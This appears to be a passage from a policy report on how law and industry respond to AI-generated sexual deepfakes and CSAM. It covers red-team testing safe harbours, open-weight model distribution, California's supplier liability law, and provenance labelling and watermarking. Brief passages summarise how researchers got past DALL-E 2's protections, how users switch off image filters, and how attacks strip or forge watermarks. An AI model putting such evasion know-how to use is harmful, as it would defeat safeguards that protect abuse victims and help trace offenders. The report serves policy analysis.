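The Online Safety Act's duties also apply to terrorism and fraud, so the chatbot proposal was potentially much broader than Kidron's amendment. Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism laws, had identified a gap that affects these harms too. According to another peer's summary of his view, chatbots do not trigger the duties because the law does not regard software as having the necessary intent. If the duties were extended after the Grok scandal, sexual deepfakes would influence the rules for other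 AI output, but through an existing general law.

### The American debate over a safe harbour

American testers have no comparable protection. The Supreme Court's 2002 decision protects some wholly synthetic images, but this helps testers little because they cannot know in advance whether the images a model produces will be protected.

Riana Pfefferkorn, the Stanford researcher who criticised the Aylo settlement, wants Congress to create a safe harbour for companies that test their models for CSAM, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. She repeated the proposal in The New York Times on January 12, 2026, and called for immediate hearings, according to Stanford HAI's *Riana Pfefferkorn*. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* quotes her as saying that the law doesn't distinguish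 well-meaning testers from malicious users, which deters companies from testing.

Pfefferkorn compared AI testing with computer security research, according to Newser's summary. The Justice Department protected good-faith security researchers in 2022, after major hacks by Russian adversaries. A later administration could withdraw that protection because it is a prosecution policy, so a statute would give AI testers more certainty.

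Her case is strongest for companies that already take other precautions and need to know whether those precautions work. It explains less about Grok, because the law did not prevent xAI from testing the chatbot on photographs of consenting adults. A safe harbour could also let testers harm victims. Mai and colleagues stress that creating an abusive image of a real victim harms that person again, even if the tester means well. Congress could reduce the risk by limiting who may test, how many images they may create and how long they may keep them.

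Earlier efforts dealt with different legal obstacles. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed protecting outside researchers who risk losing their accounts or being sued for breaking a company's terms of service. Companies can waive their own terms, but they cannot promise immunity from criminal prosecution. The US Copyright Office has also clarified that some AI research techniques do not violate the federal ban on breaking digital locks, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. That clarification does not help researchers when the output itself is illegal.

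Two bills in Congress address related problems, but neither would let a developer prompt a model for an illegal image to test whether it would produce one. The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, from Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim, would create a voluntary framework for finding CSAM in training data and give participants limited protection from liability, according to congress.wiki. The *Safe Cloud Storage Act*, which passed from the Senate to the House in May 2026, would protect approved cloud companies that store CSAM for law enforcement, according to BillTrack50. Mai and colleagues found no testing exemption in force at federal or state level in November.

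### Tests for weapons and cyberattacks

Testers who look for other dangerous capabilities also handle material that others could use to cause harm, but the law usually doesn't forbid the output itself. A tester who asks a model for malware can run it on the company's own computers, because the main crime is using it against someone else's. Experts can judge a model's answers about biological weapons without growing a pathogen. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested frontier models for biological and cyber risks without a special defence like the one for CSAM.

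Some laws on information raise a problem closer to that of CSAM, because a tester might need legal permission just to obtain and keep a model's answer. In Britain, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist, though a reasonable excuse is a defence. American law restricts much information about the design of nuclear weapons, even when a private person works it out independently.

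The British scheme could be useful there, especially its combination of advance approval, strict conditions and protection from prosecution. Ministers can change the list of crimes to which the testing defence applies, and the power is not expressly limited to sexual offences. However, the provision's title refers to "Obscenity etc offences", and a court might interpret the power narrowly. If ministers added the terrorism offence, that would be a clear example of a rule for sexual imagery being extended to another danger.

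No law on biological, nuclear or cyber testing appears to have drawn on the scheme so far. The EU's nudification amendment accepts CSAM tests where national law provides a defence, but it too concerns only sexual imagery. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for government testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Their bill would impose the kind of obligation Kidron wanted, but for frontier models.

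## Open models, hosting sites and suppliers

Britain's new offences punish people who make or supply tools for abuse, but mostly leave developers free to publish general-purpose image models. Other laws on sexual deepfakes do much the same. Private companies have restricted the distribution of models more than legislators have, partly because payment firms pressed them to. In California, a company that keeps providing services to a nudification site after a victim or prosecutor complains can now be liable for the site's deepfakes.

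### What a nudification site depends on

Ding and colleagues, the Brown University team, group the 11 technologies on their map into five roles.

| Role | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Creation | Training datasets, AI models, and the apps and websites that run them |
| Distribution | Sites and channels where people post the images |
| Discovery | Deepfake communities, search engines, advertising platforms, app stores |
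| Infrastructure | Developer platforms that store code and models; critical services such as cloud hosting and domain names |
| Payment | Card companies and other payment processors |

Some suppliers serve a large share of the market. Ding and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the Indicator, a news outlet, of 85 nudification sites. Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the sites, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. In May 2025, MrDeepFakes, a site for sexual deepfakes with more than 650,000 users, closed permanently after an unnamed service provider stopped serving it.

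Ding and colleagues warn that closing one app or site usually brings a replacement. They want researchers to study how pressure on one supplier affects the others, and they do not say which supplier would be the most useful target. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) identifies model developers and the sites that distribute models as "critical bottlenecks", because a few of them supply many more apps and users. But a developer can act only before it releases a model's weights, whereas a cloud host can cut off a site at any time.

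### LAION-5B and the models trained on it

LAION-5B, from the nonprofit LAION, is an index of about 5.8 billion links to online images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, a popular family of open-weight image models. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory study published in December 2023, identified 1,008 links to confirmed or likely CSAM in the dataset. Thiel compared the dataset with hashes of known CSAM, searched for similar images, and had outside organisations verify new candidates.

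LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it heard of the findings, telling Fortune (2023) that it did so "in an abundance of caution". It then compared its links with about 16 million hashes from child protection organisations. According to LAION (2024), it removed the 2,236 links that matched and released a new version with 5.5 billion links on August 30, 2024. The organisation describes 2,236 as an upper limit on the links to CSAM known to its partners, since many of the links were probably dead. This limit does not cover uncatalogued abuse images or altered copies that exact hashes miss.

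The models were harder to withdraw. The Stanford report also said that people should stop distributing image generators based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to The Decoder. That version stayed on Hugging Face, a large repository of AI models, for another eight months. The AI company Runway removed it on August 29, 2024, and called this a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. By September 7, another account had uploaded a copy there. In November 2025, Hugging Face showed 2.36 million monthly downloads for that copy.

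Neither LAION nor Runway appears to have acted under a court order, though CSAM laws gave LAION an obvious reason to hurry. Its correction was also limited, because LAION cannot make people who still have the old dataset clean it with the new one. Ding and colleagues also point to research in which models could produce CSAM even after developers had filtered the training data.

### Civitai and the payment firms

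Civitai is an American site where people share image models and the pictures they make with them. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that by November 2024 the site had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month. Many of its files are variants of general models, adapted to a particular style, character or person.

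*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The Oxford Internet Institute team also labelled about 2,000 variants from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and 96 percent of these imitated women. Some of the people imitated were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

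These figures count all tools for imitating real people, not only those for sexual deepfakes. About 15 percent of the "Celebrity" variants were tagged "sexy", and far fewer were tagged "nude". But creators had a reason to hide sexual purposes, because Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people on its pages. Its rules did not clearly prohibit variants that could make such images after download. Enforcement was also uneven. Ghosh and colleagues examined 4,847 paid requests on the site and found 323 for images or models of real people, some of them explicit despite the rules.

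Payment firms did more than Civitai's own rules to limit content showing real people. In April 2025, under pressure from these firms, the site banned several kinds of extreme content and stopped creators from earning money on content showing real people, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site still lost its card processor and had to pause card payments from May 23. On May 22, Civitai said it would remove all models and images of real people. Its *Policy Update* (2025) called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners".

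Civitai's announcement also cited the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had signed that week, and the EU's AI Act. Neither law required the ban. It covered even innocent fan art of Indiana Jones, because a real actor, Harrison Ford, played him. New laws may have made payment firms more cautious, but Civitai also had an interest in blaming legislators for an unpopular decision.

Users saved many of the banned models. They uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face in an organised effort, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is only about a seventh of the Oxford count, but users put other copies elsewhere. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a nudification community on the forum 4chan, found that members shared nearly all their models through one archive. The original hosts had deleted 63 percent of the archived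 models at least once. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that tool sharing on 4chan rose briefly two months after Civitai's ban, which suggests that some users moved there.

A broader study gives a lower figure for survival. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) covers 23,947 image models from eight sites. All the models were advertised for purposes that at least one major site prohibited or restricted. About 12 percent had been banned by their original host but remained available through an archive with no content policy. Most of these models were for sexual content or copyright infringement, and only 935 imitated real people, so the figure is weak evidence about sexual deepfakes. None of these studies measured how many people gave up once Civitai stopped offering the models, so the ban could have discouraged casual users even if determined ones found copies.

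### Lawsuits, letters and app stores

Public officials first targeted the nudification sites themselves. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of a group of these sites in August 2024. His office had shut down ten sites by June 2025, according to a statement cited by Ding and colleagues. The Indicator's audit, published the following month, still found 85 sites to examine.

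In August 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked Google, Microsoft and Yahoo to steer people away from nudification tools in search results and to display warnings. In a second letter, they asked six payment services, including Visa, Mastercard and PayPal, to actively look for sellers of such tools and refuse them service. The letters created no new duty, but attorneys general can sue companies under consumer protection law.

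In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, found 55 apps in Google's app store and 47 in Apple's that could show women naked or in minimal clothing. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, though not necessarily for that purpose. Both companies removed dozens of them in response to press coverage. NBC News revealed in April that Apple had also threatened to remove Grok, a general-purpose chatbot, from its store over one kind of output, sexual deepfakes.

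### When a supplier becomes liable in California

Chiu sponsored a bill to give such requests legal force, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025) became law in October 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to any "deepfake pornography service", meaning a website, app or other service whose primary purpose is to create sexually explicit deepfakes.

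The law treats the operator of such a service as having created and disclosed the images, so a victim does not have to show that the operator published them. It also presumes the operator knew the victim had not consented, unless the operator can produce her express written consent. Telling users not to undress people without permission is not a defence.

A supplier is liable if it "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" the abuse. Because this can be hard to prove, the law offers victims and public prosecutors an easier route:

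1. The victim or prosecutor sends the supplier enough evidence to show that it is helping to keep an unlawful service running. The notice must name the service, describe in general terms what the supplier provides and include contact details. If the supplier prominently displays a complaints address or procedure, the sender must use it.
2. The supplier has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop supplying the service. A court can extend the deadline if police need more time.
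3. If the supplier misses the deadline, the law presumes that it knowingly or recklessly helped.

Instead of proving her losses, a victim can choose statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, or up to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the violation was malicious, without proving actual harm.

The deadline is much longer than the 48 hours in the Take It Down Act, which is reasonable because a supplier has to end a business relationship instead of deleting a file. But the law gives the accused service no right to object and sets no penalty for a false notice. California Civil Liberties Advocacy, a campaign group, opposed an early version over free speech and platform liability, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The law's requirement for real evidence and its focus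 on services made mainly for deepfakes should limit the harm to lawful businesses.

### A cloud host, a model repository and a developer

Suppose a woman discovers that someone used a nudification site on her photograph, and that the site runs on servers rented from a cloud company. She sends the company her evidence. If the company is still renting servers to the site 30 days later, she can sue the company and rely on the presumption.

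The cloud company's best defence is Section 230, because the California law does not apply to conduct that Section 230 protects. Victims suing xAI argue that an AI service provides the images its model makes. If they are right, the nudification site provides its images, and the cloud company is hosting someone else's content. The woman could reply that she is suing over the company's decision to keep the site as a customer, not over anything it published. No court appears to have decided this point under the new law.

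A model repository such as Hugging Face faces less legal risk. Its primary purpose is not to create deepfakes, and deleting its copy of a model would not stop the nudification site if the site had already downloaded it. But if the repository ran the model on its own servers and sent the site finished images, it would be in a similar position to the cloud host. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering this kind of access to 3,930 of the models in their study.

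An original developer that only released the weights has even less connection to the site. It has no account to close, so the 30-day procedure does not fit. The woman would have to prove that the developer knowingly or recklessly helped, which would be hard unless it had promoted the model for nudification. A developer that sold the site access to a model on its own servers, as plaintiffs allege xAI did with Grok, would be an ordinary supplier. The law therefore creates more risk for a company that runs a model for others than for one that gives it away, even though only the company running the model can later cut off an abuser.

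### The dispute over open weights

Kamachee and colleagues argue against careless open releases using two examples from 2022. OpenAI kept its image generator DALL-E 2 on its own servers, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked some requests and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got past some of these protections, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of the model for sexual deepfakes. Stability AI released the weights of Stable Diffusion with a licence and a sexual-content filter, but it could not enforce the licence on other people's computers, and users could switch off the filter.

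The researchers see the same pattern in video, where a few open-weight models dominate online communities for AI-generated sexual content. They conclude that developers who release capable video models without filtering the training data or adding adequate safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced.

Their evidence is suggestive but has gaps. They counted search results and used sexual content in general as a stand-in for non-consensual content. OpenAI and Stability AI also filtered their training data differently, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of open weights. Grok produced sexual deepfakes even though xAI ran it on its own servers, so keeping a model closed is not enough to prevent them.

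Supporters of open release answer that developers cannot foresee or control how others use a model. They argue that if developers were liable for every later modification, they would stop publishing weights, and only companies with closed models would remain. Critics of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed in 2024, made a similar argument. LAION argues that open datasets allow outsiders to find faults and help correct them. The Stanford study supports this, because Thiel could not have examined a company's secret training data in the same way. But the argument is weaker for models, since finding a fault in released weights does not repair the copies that people already have.

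Whether liability would end open release depends on what the law required. Strict liability for every modified version might well end it, because developers of open models can hardly prevent all deepfakes, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. If the law instead required reasonable precautions before release, a developer could filter its data, test the model and publish it without being liable for everyone who later retrained it. Under that rule, some abuse would continue, and some lawful adult content would become harder to make.

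### Do any of these rules bind a general open-weight model?

No rule made for sexual imagery clearly prevents a developer from releasing a general-purpose open-weight model. The Take It Down Act regulates platforms, the EU's ban applies to systems rather than models, and the laws in California, Tennessee and Britain focus on a tool's purpose or design. Minnesota's suspended law mentions downloads, but Ding and colleagues think it doesn't cover models.

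Arkansas comes closest, because its law on image generators without reasonable safeguards could apply to a developer of open-weight models. A filter that users can switch off might not count as a reasonable safeguard. The law would still not affect a language model that cannot make images.

The class action in California against xAI and Stability AI is more likely to produce a broader rule, because product liability does not depend on the kind of harm. If a court held Stability AI responsible for foreseeable misuse of model weights it had released, victims of other harms could cite the decision against developers of other open models. The court has not yet ruled on this.

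Private rules have already gone further. Civitai's ban began with pressure over sexual content but now covers every image of a real person, so it meets the test for a rule that has carried over to other material. It is only one website's policy, though, and Civitai says it may allow models of real people again if it can verify consent. Payment firms were able to force the ban because Civitai needed to charge its users. They have much less influence over a developer or an archive that gives its models away.

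## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Rules on marking AI-generated content already cover almost every subject. The EU, California, China and India all require AI companies to attach information about where a piece of content came from and whether AI made it. These laws are not strong evidence that sexual deepfakes set the rules for AI, because most of the officials involved were more worried about deception, fraud and false news, and a label does little for someone shown in a fake nude.

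### How marking works, and how it fails

A visible label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as an icon in the corner of a picture. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes labelling from marking, which embeds a signal for software to detect. Labels are useful because people are bad at spotting fakes. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a Microsoft study in which participants identified AI-generated images correctly only 62 percent of the time.

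A label helps only if someone adds it and nobody crops it out. In 2025 the Indicator, the outlet that audited nudification sites, posted 516 AI-generated items on large platforms, which labelled only about 30 percent of them correctly.

Signed metadata is information stored in the file alongside the picture. The leading standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). An image generator that follows the standard writes a statement that it made the picture, computes a cryptographic hash of the picture, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone can then use software to check the signature against the company's public certificate and compute the hash again. The check fails if someone has changed the picture or the statement after they were signed.

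This makes the metadata hard to forge but not hard to remove. A screenshot copies the picture without the metadata, and many platforms delete metadata when a user uploads a file. A picture without metadata could be a real photograph or a fake whose metadata was removed.

A valid signature also proves only who signed a statement, not that the statement is true. In September 2025 a user got a Nikon camera to sign a picture as an authentic photograph even though the camera had not taken it, and Nikon revoked the certificates for its signing feature. In 2024 Meta made the opposite mistake and put "Made with AI" labels on real photographs, partly because editing software had recorded minor retouching in the metadata. It changed the wording to "AI info" after photographers complained.

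A watermark is a pattern hidden in the picture itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In one common design, developers train two neural networks together. The first encodes a string of bits by slightly changing many pixels, and the second reads the bits. Google uses a watermark called SynthID and works on such tools with companies including OpenAI, Apple and NVIDIA, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

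Compression and resizing damage some of a watermark's bits, so the detector has to tolerate errors, and this creates false alarms. Suppose a watermark has 32 bits and the detector reads random bits from an unmarked picture. The chance that all 32 match is 1 in 2^32, or about 1 in 4.3 billion. If the detector accepts up to four wrong bits, 41,449 patterns count as a match and the chance rises to about 1 in 100,000. A platform that checked 100 million unmarked pictures a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them. Accepting fewer wrong bits would reduce these false alarms, but the detector would miss more damaged watermarks.

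Skilled attackers can remove most watermarks. In *Erasing the Invisible*, a 2024 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, the winning team removed 95.7 percent of the watermarks with little visible damage to the pictures. Kassis and Hengartner's *UnMarker* (2025) attacked seven watermarking schemes, and the best detector then found only 43 percent of the marks. Other researchers have copied a watermark from a generated picture onto a real photograph, which could let someone dismiss genuine evidence as fake.

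These results come from experts who were trying to defeat the watermarks. A teenager who sends a fake nude to a group chat may not know that the picture has a watermark, so even a removable one can be useful evidence.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a form that software can read and to make it detectable as AI-generated. Deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI, must visibly label deepfakes. The act's definition of deepfakes covers realistic fakes of objects, places and events as well as people.

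Both duties started on August 2, 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks. The nudification ban also took effect on December 2. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine for a large company that fails to mark content at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, less than half the maximum for breaking the ban.

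A voluntary code of practice, published in June, describes how to comply. CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* reports that about 190 organisations have signed it, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that providers will usually need at least two layers of marking, because one technique rarely meets all the act's requirements. For pictures, this generally means signed metadata and a watermark, which may survive if someone strips the metadata.

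Signatories must also offer a detection tool, normally for free. Police, regulators, journalists and independent researchers get unlimited free access. By February 2, 2027, companies must make their watermark detectors work together, so that someone with a suspicious picture does not have to try each company's detector.

The official reasons for Article 50 have little to do with sex. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, along with damage to democracy and public trust. Their examples of deepfakes, none of them sexual, include a politician's speech, a podcast with cloned voices, a message from a chief executive and a misleading picture of a product. The Commission does mention CSAM and non-consensual intimate images, in a warning that labelling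 them does not make them lawful.

The timing also suggests that sexual deepfakes did not drive the rule. The Commission included a duty to disclose deepfakes in its first draft of the AI Act in 2021, almost five years before Grok flooded X with sexualised pictures.

EU legislators did not connect labelling to sexual deepfakes when they added the nudification ban. The preamble to the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) bases the ban on victims' dignity, privacy and safety, and its suggested safeguards include neither labels nor watermarks. The legislators evidently wanted companies to prevent the pictures from being made, which a label cannot do.

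### California, China and India

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026. The state had postponed it from January to match the EU's timetable, according to LexBlog. The act requires makers of image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users to offer a free detection tool, hide a mark in the output and let users add a visible label.

A 2025 amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), extends the duties to other companies. From January 1, 2027, large platforms must detect provenance data and show it to users. Duties for makers of cameras and phones begin in 2028. Sites that host AI systems for download may not knowingly offer systems that don't add the required marks. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, according to the entry *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* in AGORA, a database of AI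 laws.

California's provenance rule for hosting sites is relevant to the dispute over open-weight models because it will restrict which models a repository such as Hugging Face can distribute, whether or not anyone uses them to make sexual images. None of the laws on sexual deepfakes clearly does this.

Concern about deceptive deepfakes prompted the original act, according to the National Law Review. The California Initiative on Technology and Democracy, which campaigns against AI-made election disinformation, was behind the 2025 amendment.

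Some evidence links the original act to sexual deepfakes. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 19, 2024, together with two bills on sexual deepfakes, and his office announced all three in one press release. Signing them together probably gave the watermarking bill some useful publicity. But legislators put the new crime and the reporting procedure for victims in the other two bills, which suggests that they did not expect watermarks to serve the same purposes.

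China's labelling measures have applied since September 1, 2025. AI services must visibly label content that could mislead the public and add metadata that identifies the provider and the item. Platforms must check for this metadata and warn users about suspected synthetic content. The country's internet regulator justified the measures by citing the misuse of generative tools and the spread of false information.

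India comes closest to combining labels with protection for victims of sexual deepfakes. Its amended rules for intermediaries, which took effect on February 20, 2026, require platforms to label synthetic content, and DW reports that the labels must be permanent. LawChakra (2026) reports that platforms have three hours to remove content that a court or the government has declared illegal, and two hours for non-consensual nudity and deepfakes. The previous limits were 24 to 36 hours.

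The Indian government published its draft rules in October 2025, before the Grok episode. In an explanatory note, it gave non-consensual intimate imagery as one reason for them, alongside fabricated political content and financial fraud. Sexual deepfakes affected the removal deadlines more clearly than the labelling duty, which covered AI-generated content in general from the start.

On this evidence, provenance law is mostly a counterexample to the claim that sexual deepfakes are setting the general rules for AI. It is a general framework, but officials built it mainly to stop people from being fooled. Even if politicians also had sexual deepfakes in mind without saying so, the rules are much better suited to preventing deception, as their effect on victims shows.

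### What a label does for a victim

The pictures that Grok posted on X in January were in effect labelled, because they came from the chatbot's own account. A woman's colleagues could tell that AI had made the picture, but could still see what looked like her naked body. The label did not restore her privacy or her choice about who sees her that way. Some of the women depicted are suing xAI over harm that did not depend on anyone mistaking the pictures for photographs.

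A label can prevent harms that depend on people believing a picture is real. An employer who knows that a picture is fake has less reason to dismiss the person in it, and a blackmailer loses some power if a detector can show that the picture is synthetic. But neither labels nor detectors reduce the humiliation or the sexual threat.

A defendant under the US Take It Down Act might argue that a prominently labeled picture does not meet the act's definition of a digital forgery. The European Commission, however, advises that a label should not affect whether a picture is judged illegal.

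Article 50's labelling duty also doesn't cover many people who make sexual deepfakes, because it exempts purely personal use, as does the ban on using AI to make such deepfakes. One of the Commission's examples is a private individual who makes deepfakes and spreads them on social media. The company whose tool he used must still mark its output, but a nudification site that ignores the ban on its main product is unlikely to comply with a rule on watermarks.

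### Tracing a picture to an account

Provenance is more useful to victims as evidence. Many victims do not know who made the image, as Minnesota pointed out in the xAI case, and a hidden mark could help identify that person. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude of herself on a forum and goes to the police. They run the picture through the AI companies' detectors, and one detector finds its company's watermark. If the mark contains a number unique to that picture, the company can look up which account requested it. With a court order, the police can then get the account's email address, payment details and login records, and search the suspect's phone for the original file.

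The four legal systems support this to different degrees. California requires the hidden mark to include the provider's name, the system, the time and a unique identifier. China's metadata includes a content number. According to Outlook Money's *India's IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026), platforms in India must embed unique identifiers and "non-removable metadata" so that people can trace the origin of AI content, though a screenshot does not preserve ordinary metadata.

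The EU has deliberately kept the creator's identity out of its marks. The European Commission explains that Article 50 concerns how a picture was made, and that companies should not process information about the creator for marking and detection. The police would still learn from a mark which company to ask, and that company might have account records kept for another lawful reason.

Labels and watermarks can also help once the police have a suspect. Under the Take It Down Act, prosecutors must prove different things about real and synthetic pictures, and a watermark could show which kind they have. In CSAM cases, it could be a sign that the child may not exist, which would give investigators more time to find children who do. A watermark alone could not prove that the child doesn't exist, because a person can also use AI to edit a photograph of a real child.

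A watermark is weaker proof of who made the picture. Somebody else may have used the account, or an attacker may have forged the mark. Zhang and colleagues note that running an open-weight model on one's own computer leaves no record with a provider, which makes it harder to deter people by threatening to identify them. Tracing will therefore work best against careless users of mainstream services. That group is large enough to matter, since Grok's public replies on X came from such a service.

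### The cost to anonymity

Police can use a unique identifier in an AI-generated file to trace a man who made a fake nude of his colleague, but they can also use one to trace a satirist who mocked a minister. This danger is greater where the government has wide powers over speech. DW points out that Indian authorities can order platforms to remove anything illegal under any of the country's laws, including those on national security and public order. Unique identifiers could also make it easier for them to find the person who made the content.

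A company can reduce the risk by putting a random number in the picture and keeping the link between that number and the user's account in its own records. Strangers with a detector would then learn that AI made the picture, but not who requested it. The law could require a court order to identify the user, limit such orders to serious crimes, and make companies delete the records after a fixed period. California already forbids detection tools from revealing personal information. Even with these limits, hackers could steal the company's records of who requested each picture.

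Requiring traceable accounts seems justified for a service that edits photographs of real people, where the danger to others is obvious and victims often have no other way to identify the offender. The requirement is harder to justify for text or cartoons, and offenders who use their own computers would escape it anyway. But a company cannot know which of its pictures will later become evidence. If legislators required traceable accounts to help people shown in sexual deepfakes, the company would probably keep records on everyone who used its image generator, and a rule meant for sexual deepfakes would then have changed provenance law for everyone else.

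## What general and frontier AI laws have taken from these rules

Frontier AI laws appear to have taken none of their main duties from laws on sexual imagery. Those in California, New York and Illinois rely on published safety plans, incident reports and audits, which have other origins. Child protection has affected these laws indirectly, through the dispute in Washington over whether states may regulate AI. Concerns about child protection helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Since then, the White House has been more willing to let states legislate on child protection than on frontier AI.

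### The moratorium of 2025

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium would have stopped more than 1,000 bills in state legislatures, according to Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025). It could also have halted enforcement of Tennessee's deepfake laws, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025).

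Senator Marsha Blackburn, the sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, and Ted Cruz, who wrote the Senate's version of the moratorium, negotiated a compromise at the end of June. The moratorium would have lasted five years and applied only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money. States could have kept general laws on children's online safety, deceptive practices and the use of a person's name or likeness. The Daily Caller News Foundation also listed child sexual abuse content among the exceptions.

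A state law qualified for these exceptions only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. An AI company could therefore have challenged a law that protected children by making image generators install filters, over the cost of those filters.

Blackburn abandoned the deal in less than 24 hours, according to Andrews's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. She said it was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most" and complained that Congress kept failing to pass its own AI laws while the states passed theirs. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, called the compromise "Section 230 on steroids". On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

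Child safety probably decided the vote to remove the moratorium, though the margin makes the result look more certain than it was. Andrews counted Blackburn among four Republicans who had openly opposed the moratorium from the start. The Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to reach 51 votes, and three would have produced a tie. Once the deal collapsed, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium.

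Other motives mattered. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* says 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, and many of them wanted to defend their states' powers. Cantwell named robocalls and self-driving cars alongside deepfakes. But one of the governors, Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, said after the vote that states could now "protect our kids", according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025).

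The vote preserved every kind of state AI law, including those unrelated to children. California enacted its frontier law, SB 53, three months later. Concern for children therefore helped keep frontier regulation possible, although states could also have avoided the compromise by refusing the money.

### Which laws the order protects in practice

President Trump's executive order of December 2025 exempts child-safety laws from its proposal to Congress, but not from its other provisions. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation warned its supporters about this limit in *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI*. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center complained that the president's AI adviser had been telling Republican governors otherwise.

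In *Well, At Least the Anti-States' Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), the Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn predicted that officials would in practice leave child-safety laws alone under every part of the order, not just where the exception applied. She reasoned that suing a state over a CSAM law would look terrible, and that the government had too few staff to challenge every state AI law. She expected the government to concentrate on broad laws such as those of California and Colorado.

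Pfefferkorn also reasoned that most state laws on AI-generated CSAM do not conflict with the order's aim of a "minimally burdensome" national policy, because they punish the person who makes or shares an image and put little burden on AI companies. This reveals a weakness in the exception, since laws aimed at the tool do burden companies. The Justice Department joined xAI's challenge to Colorado's general AI act, as her reasoning suggested it would, but it also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools. That ban protects adults as well as children, so the case only partly tests her prediction. Still, the department's position suggests that the federal government is least tolerant of the sexual deepfake laws that matter most to AI companies.

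Frontier laws have no such protection. The order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directs the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws, including any that may unconstitutionally compel AI developers to disclose or report information. Frontier laws are obvious candidates because they require published safety plans and incident reports. The department missed its deadline of March 11, 2026, and had still not released the list later that month, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026).

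### "Generally applicable" laws

The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, changed the wording of the exception. The framework would let states enforce "generally applicable laws protecting children", such as bans on CSAM, even when AI generated the material. It would also stop states from regulating AI development, unduly burdening the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or penalising developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

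Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, points out that lawyers sometimes use "general applicability" for laws that do not single out the subject at issue. On that reading, a state could apply its old CSAM law to AI images but might be unable to enforce a child-safety law written specifically for AI. The executive order had promised to spare a broader category, "State AI laws" on child safety.

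The difference matters to a state with several kinds of AI law:

- An ordinary ban on CSAM would survive under either version.
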